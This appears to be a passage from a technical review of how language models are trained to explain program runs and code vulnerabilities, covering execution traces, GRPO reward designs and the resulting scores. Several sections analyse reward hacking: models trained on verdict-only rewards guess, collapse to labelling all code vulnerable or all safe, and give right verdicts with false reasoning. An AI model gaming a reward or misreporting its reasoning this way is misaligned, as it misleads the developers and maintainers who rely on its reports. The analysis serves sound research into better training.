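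### Predicting a run without running it

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) to predict the output of Python programs. The 427 programs came from two collections of programming problems and averaged 8 lines in one collection and 12 in the other. Each program had 12 inputs: five ordinary, five extreme but valid (such as an empty list), and two invalid, for which the model had to recognise that the program would fail.

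The models made 20,496 predictions, of which 1,716 (8.4%) were wrong. The error rate was 5.9% on ordinary inputs and 10.8% on extreme ones. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of input.

Abdollahi and colleagues then read the reasoning behind the wrong predictions and sorted the errors on valid inputs into nine types. The table gives approximate totals for the four models.

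| Type of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Assumes that `range(-11, 0, -1)` counts up to −1, when it produces nothing |
| Misreported output | 116 | Reaches "aaayyyaba" but answers "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaves out updates inside a loop |
| Unverified facts | 99 | Doesn't check whether 2,639 is prime (it is 7 × 13 × 29) |
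| Misread input | 97 | Gets the length of a string wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Treats two different characters as equal, so a condition seems true |
| Library functions | 55 | Gives the wrong result for an MD5 hash |
| Hallucination | 34 | Makes up large numbers, or an error that does not occur |

Computation errors make up almost half of the total. (The paper's text ranks control-flow errors among the top three, but they are seventh by its counts.) More than half of the failures began at simple statements such as assignments, not at loops or conditions. Only the last type is called "hallucination", but most of the others also involve a false statement about what the program does. An arithmetic error can invalidate a claim about whether a copy fits its buffer, but it matters less for a claim about freed memory.

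These counts leave out reasoning that reached the correct output through a wrong step, so they don't measure how often a correct prediction comes with a false explanation of the run.

The researchers also tested whether a tool could repair computation errors. For each of 439 errors, they wrote and ran a line of Python for the calculation the model had got wrong. They then gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the Python result, and asked it to continue. The number of errors fell to 181, a drop of about 59%. People had already found each mistake and written the code to correct it, so a model that had to notice its own mistakes would probably do worse. Some of the improvement may also have come from having a second attempt, an effect the researchers did not test separately.

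### From a run to a training explanation

Developers can avoid many of these errors by running the program first and asking a language model to describe what happened:

1. They choose a program and a specific input.
2. They instrument the program, either by attaching a debugger or by inserting statements that print values without changing the program's behaviour.
3. They run it and save the printed values as an execution trace.
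4. A language model, the translator, turns this record into prose.
5. A student model trains on the prose but does not see the record.

In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) used Snoop, a Python debugging tool that records each executed line, function call and changed variable. One of their programs converts numbers to base 7 recursively. For the input 100, the record contains calls with 100, 14 and 2, followed by the return values "2", "20" and "202".

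The translator, Qwen3-32B, had to use the exact recorded values and write as if it were tracing the code itself. The "blind audit" prompt similarly told a teacher model to hide the answer it had been shown. However, a student model could in principle work out everything in the record from the code and the input, which it could not do for a CVE number.

The final dataset had about 15,000 explanations. The table compares average scores on seven tests of coding, mathematics and general reasoning after different kinds of training.

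| Training material | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Explanations written without a record | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Raw records | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Records turned into prose | 58.5 | 61.5 |

The gains were modest, and models trained on raw records performed much worse. Jung and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between a debugger's output and the natural language in which the models normally reason.

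OpenAI's o3 checked a random sample of 200 explanations for faulty steps. It found none in 91.5% of those based on records, compared with 73.0% of those that Qwen3-32B wrote without a record. The final answers were right in 98.3% and 87.3%, respectively. Records therefore prevented many errors, but about one in twelve explanations based on them still had a faulty step. These figures depend on o3's judgement, and the paper reports no human check of it. The paper is also unclear about which explanations o3 graded, because the text describes training data while the table's caption refers to LiveBench, one of the tests.

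In one explanation written without a recorded run, the task was to list every arrangement of the letters in "hrf". One step included "rhn", which isn't an arrangement of those letters, but the final list correctly had "rhf", so a filter that checked only the final answer would have kept the explanation despite the error.

### Using the record as a filter

*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes TracePile, a collection of 2.6 million explanations of programs that solve competition problems, mathematics problems and standard tasks such as sorting. The teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, first traced each program without a recorded run, and the researchers then checked its trace against one.

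The teacher made five attempts at each problem. For many algorithm problems it also had to list the successive values of certain variables, and the researchers discarded explanations whose values did not match the real run. For mathematics problems they compared only the final result.

One published sample includes the code, the recorded values and the explanation. The code explores a network of nodes and notes the node from which it reached each one. This version has simpler names:

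```python
def search(links):
    n = len(links)
    seen = [False] * n
    parent = list(range(n))

    def visit(u):
        seen[u] = True
        for v in range(n):
            if links[u][v] and not seen[v]:
                parent[v] = u
                visit(v)

    for u in range(n):
        if not seen[u]:
            visit(u)
    return parent
```

The input has four nodes. Node 0 links to every node, node 1 to itself and node 3, node 2 to itself and nodes 0 and 3, and node 3 to nodes 0 and 1. The teacher had to explain how `parent` changes.

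| Value of `parent` | Reason given in the explanation |
|---|---|
| [0, 1, 2, 3] | Each node starts as its own parent |
| [0, 0, 2, 3] | Node 0 links to node 1, which is unvisited |
| [0, 0, 2, 1] | Node 1 links to node 3, which is unvisited |
| [0, 0, 0, 1] | The search returns to node 0 and finds node 2 unvisited |

All of this is correct, but comparing the explanation with the record checks only the left column. The explanation is also right that the search turns back at node 3 because it has already visited both nodes that node 3 links to. If the teacher had written that node 3 has no links, the values of `parent` would have been the same and the false claim would have passed the comparison.

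Two other published samples contain errors of this kind. In one, a program converts a word to upper or lower case, and the explanation includes a step called "Appending Newline Character" that the code does not perform. In the other, the code passes the name "Bob Smith" to `range`, which needs a whole number. Python would stop with an error, but the explanation describes a successful run. Somebody may have replaced the original node numbers with names after the check. Chen and colleagues give no error rate for the samples they kept, so it is unclear how common such mistakes are.

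They trained four base models on TracePile. The table shows scores before and after this training, without any further instruction tuning.

| Base model | Mathematics, average of nine tests | Predicting program output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8 → 63.4 | 2.0 → 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 → 64.8 | 1.6 → 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 → 78.8 | 40.3 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.9 → 76.4 | 14.0 → 44.8 |

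The second column of scores measures something closer to explaining code, but some of the untrained models followed instructions poorly, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format. In a fairer comparison, every version of Qwen2.5-Coder received general instruction training. Its score for predicting output was 29.8 without TracePile and 35.5 with it. Training on CodeI/O, a collection of explanations with feedback only on the final output, lowered the score to 17.6. The two collections contain different programs, so the checks on intermediate values may not account for the whole gap.

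Not every score improved. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 50.9 to 44.8 on the competition problems in MATH.

### Recording only the main steps

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes MIMIC, a system that starts from 10,008 programming-contest problems with correct solutions. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rewrites each problem as an everyday story, so that students are less likely to recall a memorised program. It also inserts print statements into the solution. After the program runs, the model checks the output against the known answer and writes an explanation in the story's terms.

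Students see the story but not the code, so they learn to solve a problem step by step as the program did, rather than to explain code they are given.

MIMIC's records are much sparser than Snoop's. The prompt limits the model to 20 printed lines and rules out printing on every pass through an innermost loop. With so few printed lines, the translator has to "fill in the reasoning between them".

In one published example, the task is to order the fragments "zb", "f", "z", "qk" and "q" so that they form the alphabetically earliest string. The record contains only the original list, the sorted list and the final string, "fqkqzbz". The explanation adds four comparisons. One is that "qkq" comes before "qqk", so "qk" must precede "q". All four are correct, but the translator generated them itself, and the program may have compared different pairs. MIMIC checks only the program's final output, so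 a wrong comparison could have entered the training data.

Zhang and colleagues produced about 114,000 explanations for supervised fine-tuning but did not measure how many contained errors. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on an equal mix of MIMIC explanations and ordinary mathematics solutions. Average scores rose by 1.5 to 3.6 points in general reasoning and 0.8 to 8.5 points in mathematics.

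Compared with training on the mathematics solutions alone, which is a better baseline, the mix added 0.3 to 1.9 points in general reasoning and 0.5 to 5.2 points in mathematics. The 5.2-point gain came entirely from the small AIME test. On CRUXEval, where a model must find an input that makes a function produce a given output, fine-tuning helped both Qwen models slightly but lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 44.8 to 38.9.

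After this kind of training, a student model can also give a correct answer with a false step in its explanation. In one example that the paper presents as a success, a Qwen3-8B model trained on MIMIC problems with reinforcement learning had to remove every leading "5" and "f" from a string that began "5ff8". It explained that it would start from the third character, which would have left an "f" at the front, but its answer correctly started with the "8".

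Zhang and colleagues also compared MIMIC with the earlier datasets. They found that training on Jung and colleagues' data lowered Qwen3-4B's general reasoning average from 58.9 to 47.2, although the original study had found a gain on different tests. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, while the original study left it on. Their comparison with TracePile's method isn't usable, because the scores they give for that method are identical to those they report elsewhere for training on raw contest problems.

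### A record covers one input

None of the three groups tested whether their students could explain vulnerabilities, which is harder in several ways. An explanation based on a run of the network example with `n` set to 7 would be accurate but not mention a flaw. One run with `n` set to 99 reveals the overrun, but a few successful runs with other inputs can't show that the code is safe.

MIMIC reduces this problem by generating 20 inputs for each program, some aimed at particular branches. The records are then more likely to include unusual behaviour, but they still don't support claims about every input. The students also receive the input as part of the question, whereas someone looking for a vulnerability has to work out which input is dangerous.

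Filtering recorded runs can remove the most useful ones. Jung and colleagues discarded programs that crashed, used random numbers or ran for more than five seconds, as well as records of more than 300 lines. These filters make sense for training in general reasoning, but an explanation of a vulnerability often has to account for a crash. Races between threads are also hard to record because they depend on timing, so two runs with the same input may behave differently.

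### Code that cannot run alone

The programs in these datasets are small and complete, whereas a vulnerable function often depends on a large project. To reproduce the PJSIP flaw described earlier, a tester needs the faulty `scanner` state that the function's caller creates. The tester could build the whole library and send it a malformed message, but that requires a compatible compiler, the right version of the code and the library's dependencies. A flaw in a kernel driver may also require a particular device.

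The alternative is to write a small program that sets up the structure and calls the function directly. This is easier, but the tester may create a state that no real caller could produce. The record would then accurately describe a run that can't happen in the real program.

An ordinary record of variable values may also miss memory errors. In a use-after-free, the program can read the old value from freed memory and continue normally. To expose the error, the record has to include when the program allocated and freed each block of memory. Python manages memory automatically, so the Python programs usually used for training give a student model few examples of such errors. Abdollahi and colleagues similarly warn that their findings may not apply to languages that handle memory or concurrency differently.

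### What a reproduced crash confirms

A reproduced crash is strong evidence of a bug because it shows that a particular build of the program fails on a particular input, but the explanation in the bug report may still be wrong.

In the cache example, the explanation wrongly attributed the error to `cache_remove` and the counter read that follows it. If a tester evicted an entry whose counter is 1, a memory-error detector would report a use-after-free, which matches the model's verdict. A tester who looked only for a crash of the right type would then see the false explanation as confirmed.

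The crash details could reveal the mistake, because such tools usually report where the program freed the memory and where it used it again. Here the second location would be in `audit_log`, not at the counter. The repair suggested by the explanation would also fail to prevent the crash. But a wrong explanation can still lead to a repair that works. Deleting the call to `audit_log` would prevent this crash, even if the programmer still believed that `cache_remove` frees the entry.

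A crash in the expected place can also fit more than one explanation. In the network example, with `MAX` and the buffer size both at 100, one explanation might be that the program never checks `n`, and another that the check ignores the doubling. Both predict an overrun when `n` is 99, but only the second is true. Running the program with `n` set to 150 would distinguish them, because the check would then prevent the copy.

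A crash in testing does not mean that an attacker could cause it. The tester may have called the function in a way the real program never does, or used settings that only the program's owner can change.

A failed attempt to reproduce a crash is even weaker evidence. The bug may exist only in another version, or the tester may have chosen the wrong input. JFrog's failure to trigger the bugs described in the fake SQLite advisories was therefore less conclusive than the contradictions it found in the source code.

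## Rewarding explanations that can be checked

In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own explanations and is scored on them, instead of copying a teacher's. This can favour true explanations over false ones, but only if the score depends on whether the explanation is true. Many developers score only the verdict, which is easy to check, and a model can get the verdict right by guessing.

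### Why a verdict-only reward encourages guessing

Most of the systems below use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each function, the model writes a group of answers, typically eight or sixteen, and each answer receives a reward *R*. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. In the simplest version, the size of the push on answer *i* is

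*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*).

Suppose a model analyses a vulnerable function eight times. Four answers say "vulnerable", but only two of those give the right cause. If every correct verdict earns 1 point, the average is 0.5 and all four answers score 0.5 above it, so training reinforces the wrong explanations as strongly as the right ones. If an answer must also give the right cause to earn the point, the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces the two right explanations, which score 0.75 above the average, and discourages the two wrong ones, which score 0.25 below it.

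Figures from *VULPO* suggest that a verdict-only reward would often reward wrong explanations. DeepSeek-R1 correctly called code vulnerable in 5,527 answers. It named the right CWE type in 1,907 of them, but 14.3% of those gave the wrong cause. Of the 3,620 answers with the wrong type, 7.5% gave the right cause. Only about 1,900 answers therefore identified the actual flaw, but all 5,527 would have received full reward.

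The effect is easiest to measure on programs that can run. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on short synthetic Python programs. One reward counted only whether the model correctly predicted a program's output, or an input that would produce a given output. The other gave half its weight to questions about the run, such as which statement comes next and what value a variable takes. A program checked the answers to these questions against a recorded run. The table shows accuracy on a separate test.

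| Training | Final output | Variable values | Path through the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.3 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
| Output reward | 77.3 | 65.1 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then output reward | 82.3 | 67.2 | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then output and step reward | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.0 |

The output reward raised output accuracy by 17 points but barely changed path accuracy. The step reward raised path accuracy to 73.0%, though part of that gain probably came from practice, because the test questions resemble those used in training. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also rewards predicted intermediate values, because models trained only on outputs often reach correct answers through inconsistent reasoning. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), researchers in mathematics noticed this problem in 2022, when training on final answers alone often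 produced "flaky" reasoning.

Most vulnerable functions can't run on their own, so developers of vulnerability detectors need some other check. Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, scored the explanation's form. A correct verdict earned 4 points and a correct layout another 4. An explanation of *n* tokens also earned

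5 × log(*n* + 1) / log(2001)

points for length, which is about 4.1 points for 500 tokens. There were smaller adjustments for whether the last step added anything to the answer, and an incoherent explanation scored nothing. No part of the reward compared the explanation with the code.

When Simoni and colleagues gave verdict and form equal weight in the reward, Llama 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B learned to call all 5,904 test functions vulnerable, although only half were. A model has trouble leaving this state because, once it always gives the same verdict, all its answers about a function earn the same verdict points, and only length and layout change the score. The researchers avoided this by shifting weight from form to verdict during training, and accuracy on the same test set rose to 67% for Qwen and 62% for Llama 8B. They did not test whether the explanations were true.

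In July 2026, Li and colleagues reported a milder version of the same drift in *Graph Is the Verifier*. A model trained with a verdict-only reward called both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under a reward that also covered evidence and weakness type. The verdict-only reward scores a guess the same as an investigation that reaches the same verdict, which is enough to explain the drift. Li and colleagues argue instead that the model exploited the more common label, but neither label should be more common, because each vulnerable function is paired with a repaired one.

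### Four rewards on the same data

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang compared four rewards for training Qwen3-4B, which they had already fine-tuned on filtered teacher traces.

| Reward | How an answer earns points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | +1 if correct, −1 if not | Ended below the fine-tuned model |
| Weakness type | +1 if the CWE type matches closely enough, −1 if not | Called nearly all code safe |
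| Root cause | +1 if a judge finds that the cause matches the CVE description, fix message and patch, −1 if not | Improved |
| Specification | A judge grades type (weight 0.4), location (0.2) and reasoning (0.4) against notes written for that sample | Improved more efficiently |

The collapse under the weakness-type reward follows from some simple arithmetic. Suppose half of the functions are vulnerable. A model that always answers "safe" earns +1 on one half and −1 on the other, for an average of 0. A model that looks for flaws, names the right type for a share *c* of the vulnerable functions and recognises a share *s* of the safe ones earns an average of

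*c* + *s* − 1.

If a model names the right type only 10% of the time, it has to recognise more than 90% of the safe functions to do better than always answering "safe".

Li, Yu and Wang give the same explanation in words, but it can't be complete, because the root-cause reward did not lead to collapse even though naming the root cause is usually harder than naming the type. They credit the judge with separating sound analyses from labels that were correct by luck, which would at least make the rewards more consistent from one answer to the next.

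*VULPO* reports a drift towards "safe" even with a more detailed reward. It counters this by multiplying the reward by a weight above 1 for vulnerable code, and by another weight that is larger for functions the model usually gets wrong. Together, the two weights raised the success rate on the pair test from 19.9% to 22.6%, and the share of pairs with at least one success in eight attempts from 44.9% to 53.9%. Training was worst and least stable when the reward scored only the verdict, not the location or cause. Restoring the location score helped somewhat, and restoring the cause score helped most.

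The final model in *From SFT to RL*, trained with the specification reward, succeeded in 21.1% of attempts on the pair test. The fine-tuned model scored 15.0%, and a Qwen3-4B trained with Simoni and colleagues' method scored 11.5%. The last figure comes from a reimplementation because Simoni and colleagues had not released their model. These scores and the better rewards all depend on a judge model, although a second judge gave nearly the same results.

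### Citing evidence from a code graph

Li and colleagues wanted to reward evidence without using a judge. Their system, VulAgentRL, lets a 7-billion-parameter model query a code property graph of the whole project, because most of the vulnerable functions they examined could not be assessed from their own code alone. The model can retrieve a function's callers, the functions it calls, and the data-flow paths into and out of it. It then submits a report with a verdict, a CWE type and a list of graph nodes as evidence.

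In one example, the model examines a flaw in the media player mpv, where an attacker may control a format string (the template that sets how a printing function reads its other inputs). The model rules out a check that might have made the code safe, traces the string back to a web address supplied by the user, and cites the nodes that show this.

Every node in the graph has a permanent number, so a program can find the exact node a citation refers to. Comparing quoted code would be less reliable, because renaming a variable or changing the layout could break the match.

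The model first learned to investigate from the traces described earlier. Claude Opus 4.7, the teacher, wrote them with at most the weakness type as a hint. It listed each function's inputs and dangerous operations, proposed ways to exploit them, and queried the graph for evidence that supported or contradicted each suspected flaw.

The filter kept a trace only if its report was readable and gave the correct verdict, and every node it cited existed and lay within two links of the patched function. This removed invented citations and many irrelevant ones, but it also removed traces that cited genuine evidence further away. A trace could still pass if it described a real, nearby node wrongly.

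### How the reward adds up

The student then trained with GRPO, writing eight reports on each function. The reward for a report is

*R* = 0.6 × verdict + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × type.

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. The type score is 1 for the exact CWE type, 0.5 for its direct parent or child in the catalogue, and 0 otherwise. The evidence score is the F1 overlap between the nodes in the report and those the teacher cited. An unreadable report scores 0.

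Suppose the teacher cited six nodes and the student cites four, three of which match. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/6, so the evidence score is

2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

The table shows the total for this report and for some weaker ones about the same vulnerable function.

| Report | Verdict | Evidence | Type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict and type, three of four nodes match | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
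| Right verdict and type, no nodes match | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Right verdict only | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Wrong verdict, all nodes match | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Li and colleagues give 0.4 as the maximum for a wrong verdict, but their definition makes the type score zero whenever the verdict is wrong, so the maximum is 0.2.

GRPO compares each report with the others in its group, so it can discourage a report with no matching evidence even though that report still earns 0.80. If seven such reports earn 0.80 and one with matching evidence earns 0.92, the average is 0.815. GRPO then reinforces the report with matching evidence, which is 0.105 above the average, and discourages the others, which are 0.015 below it. A verdict-only reward would give all eight the same score, and the model would learn nothing from that group.

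Safe code has no weakness type, so a correct "safe" report can earn at most 0.8. The reward therefore favours "vulnerable" reports. If a model can name the likely type and its expected evidence score is the same either way, flagging a function has the higher expected reward once the probability *p* that the function is vulnerable exceeds about 43%, the point above which 0.8*p* is greater than 0.6(1 − *p*).

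The evidence score measures agreement with Claude Opus 4.7, so a student loses points if it finds a different but equally good piece of evidence. Citing the expected nodes earns points even if the student has misunderstood the code. The reward also doesn't depend on what the student writes about those nodes.

### VulAgentRL's results

Li and colleagues tested the model on projects that were not in its training data. It did better than every other system they tried on the pair test, scored here by verdicts alone.

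| System | Pairs with both verdicts correct |
|---|---|
| VulAgentRL | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.3% |
| VulTrial, in which several models debate the verdict | 22.1% |
| A step-by-step prompt from the PrimeVul study | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.2% |
| JitVul, an agent that can look up callers and called functions | 5.1% |

The lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). On single functions the two were almost level, with 63.3% and 62.1% correct. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were given only the function itself, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training from that of access to the graph. Li and colleagues do not report how well Opus does when it can query the graph, although it did so as the teacher.

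The VulAgentRL paper argues that its advantage over JitVul comes from the reward rather than from having tools, because JitVul could follow the same calls and still scored low. But JitVul also lacked VulAgentRL's training on teacher traces, which could also explain the gap. The paper's comparison of training stages is better evidence, since each version tested adds one thing to the previous one.

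| Training stage | Pairs with both verdicts correct | Accuracy | Queries per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.6% | 52.3% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher traces | 26.4% | 54.5% | 7.6 |
| Verdict reward | 27.7% | 56.7% | 5.6 |
| Verdict and type | 28.9% | 58.6% | 4.6 |
| Verdict, type and evidence | 37.8% | 63.3% | 4.3 |

Fine-tuning produced the largest gain and the evidence score the next largest. In *From SFT to RL*, the verdict reward made the model worse, but here it barely improved the model. Li and colleagues call its result "evidence-free prediction", which is too strong for a model that still ran 5.6 queries per function.

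With the full reward, the model also still often gave both versions the same verdict. If every answer contained a verdict, the published figures imply that the share of pairs given the same verdict twice fell from 58% with the verdict reward to roughly half with the full one, while the share called safe twice rose from about 26% to about 32%.

The model also did better on a second collection of 648 functions from 217 other projects, where it classified 30.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 24.8% after fine-tuning alone. It would still raise many false alarms in practice, because most code is safe. With 16 safe functions for every vulnerable one, only 11.4% of its alarms were correct, up from 6.8% after fine-tuning alone.

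Reinforcement learning could not replace the fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues started GRPO from the original model, the model never queried the graph during training. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that already appears in some answers in a group, and none used the graph.

### Explanations as linked steps

Lu and colleagues instead reward an explanation for its structure and its conclusion. Their system, DAGVul, makes the model write its explanation as a directed acyclic graph, a set of linked steps with no circular reasoning. Each step, or node, is a fact repeated from the code, an inference drawn from earlier steps, or a verdict that there is a flaw or that a safeguard prevents it. For each inference, the model has to name the kind of analysis it used, such as data flow, and cite the numbered steps the inference depends on.

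The network example from the start, with `MAX` and the buffer size both at 100, could look like this:

1. Fact: `n` comes from the network.
2. Fact: the copy runs only if `n` is below 100.
3. Fact: `size` is twice `n`.
4. Fact: the buffer holds 100 bytes.
5. Inference: `size` can be as large as 198 (Steps 1, 2 and 3).
6. Verdict: the copy can overrun the buffer (Steps 4 and 5).

The format makes it harder to skip a step in the reasoning. Step 6 must cite a step that gives the possible size, and an explanation containing only the claim that "the copy is dangerous" has no such step.

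The reward has two parts:

*R* = *w*₁ × structure + *w*₂ × conclusion.

A program awards the structure score if every path that starts at a fact leads to a verdict. DeepSeek-R1 awards the conclusion score if the verdict node agrees with the known cause. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the graphs the student first trained on, so its scoring may have been biased toward explanations that resembled its own.

Neither part checks the steps in between. Suppose the model leaves out Step 3 and infers from Steps 1 and 2 that `size` is below 100, so the copy is safe. This graph is just as complete as the correct one, and only the judge can reject it. A false intermediate step doesn't lower the reward if the verdict node is right.

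Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on their 8,157 graphs. They then applied GRPO to the 2,178 samples that were short enough, with 16 answers per function. The share of complete graphs rose from 32.9% to 73.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 44.7% to 68.0% for Llama3.1-Nemo-8B. After training, more than a quarter of each model's explanations were still incomplete.

### DAGVul against the alternatives

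The test used 114 samples from SVEN, after Lu and colleagues removed those that shared a code change with the training data. The table shows reasoning F1, which requires the model to identify the right cause. Results for the basic prompt come first, followed by those for the guided prompt, which specifies the weakness type.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-Nemo-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 53.9 / 58.5 | 38.7 / 53.7 |
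| Step-by-step prompt | 65.7 / 63.9 | 39.6 / 51.7 |
| Step-by-step, with three similar cases in the prompt | 61.4 / 68.3 | 56.9 / 53.7 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher traces | 64.5 / 68.2 | 52.7 / 64.7 |
| ORPO, with flawed explanations as negative examples | 62.3 / 68.8 | 50.0 / 65.2 |
| GRPO on ordinary step-by-step answers | 58.1 / 67.3 | 56.6 / 64.2 |
| Graph prompt, no training | 60.4 / 67.6 | 35.9 / 51.6 |
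| Fine-tuning on graphs | 63.4 / 70.0 | 56.3 / 68.5 |
| DAGVul | 71.0 / 77.5 | 61.1 / 78.9 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on teacher traces helped with the guided prompt, but with the basic prompt it did no better than asking the original model to think step by step. Fine-tuning helped Llama with both prompts. Applying GRPO to ordinary step-by-step answers, with the same judge's score as a reward, left Qwen3-8B further behind the original model with the basic prompt. Lu and colleagues conclude that DAGVul's gains can't come from GRPO alone.

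The published percentages for Qwen3-8B with the basic prompt translate into counts. They fit a test with 57 vulnerable and 57 repaired functions.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Flaws correctly explained | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 57.1% | 77.2% | 44 | 33 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher traces | 51.6% | 86.0% | 49 | 46 |
| Fine-tuning on graphs | 72.7% | 56.1% | 32 | 12 |
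| DAGVul | 91.7% | 57.9% | 33 | 3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning led the model to explain five more flaws than the step-by-step prompt did, but also to raise 13 more false alarms. DAGVul almost eliminated false alarms, but it missed or wrongly explained 24 of the 57 flaws, compared with eight for ordinary fine-tuning. A maintainer with little time to read reports would probably prefer DAGVul, while a team searching for every flaw before a release might not. Most of the drop in recall came when the model learned the graph format. Reinforcement learning then removed nine false alarms and helped the model explain one more flaw.

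Both parts of the reward contributed. Removing the structure score lowered the same model's F1 from 71.0 to 64.7. Removing the judge's score lowered it to 59.7, below the 63.4 from fine-tuning on graphs alone, so rewarding only structure did harm.

DAGVul's F1 of 77.5 for Qwen3-8B with the guided prompt is much less reliable than its other scores. Lu and colleagues leave out answers that contain no usable final explanation, and the precision, recall and accuracy they report for this setup are consistent only if they left out 38 of the 114 samples. Fourteen of those must have been vulnerable functions. Counting those 14 as missed would lower the F1 to about 66, even with no extra false alarms, which is below the 70.0 from fine-tuning alone. Llama's 78.9 doesn't have this problem because it covers all 114 samples.

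Lu and colleagues also tested four models without further training.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B-Reasoning | Llama3.1-Nemo-8B-Reasoning | Qwen3-30B-Reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.0 / 68.0 | 40.9 / 53.2 | 53.6 / 67.4 | 69.6 / 67.3 |
| Step-by-step | 67.2 / 69.2 | 39.6 / 52.1 | 45.8 / 67.5 | 70.7 / 71.1 |
| With similar cases | 64.2 / 69.1 | 57.6 / 54.4 | 68.2 / 73.9 | 72.9 / 76.1 |
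| Graph | 66.1 / 68.4 | 45.8 / 55.5 | 69.4 / 65.6 | 74.6 / 68.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of all the models with the basic prompt when it simply wrote its answer as a graph. The trained Llama model scored slightly higher than Claude with the guided prompt. The test had 57 flaws, so a couple of answers can account for a difference of two or three points.

### A false claim that all of these rewards accept

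Suppose an explanation of the network example correctly blames the doubling of `n`, but adds, without support from the code, that `read_request` never returns a negative number. The explanation still earns full marks for the verdict and the weakness type, because both are right. VulAgentRL gives full marks for evidence if the explanation cites the same nodes as the teacher. In DAGVul, the unsupported claim can be included as a fact that leads to the verdict, so the structure is still complete, and a judge that compares the conclusion with the known cause will find that they match.

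A reward from a recorded run, as in *ExecVerify*, would not expose the claim either if `n` happened to be positive in that run.

The claim could still do harm. A negative `n` passes the test `n < MAX`, and C's standard copying functions treat a negative length as a very large positive one. A programmer who believed the explanation might fix only the doubling, by comparing `size` with `MAX` instead. If `copy_bytes` works like the standard functions, a stranger on the network could still overrun the buffer by sending −1.
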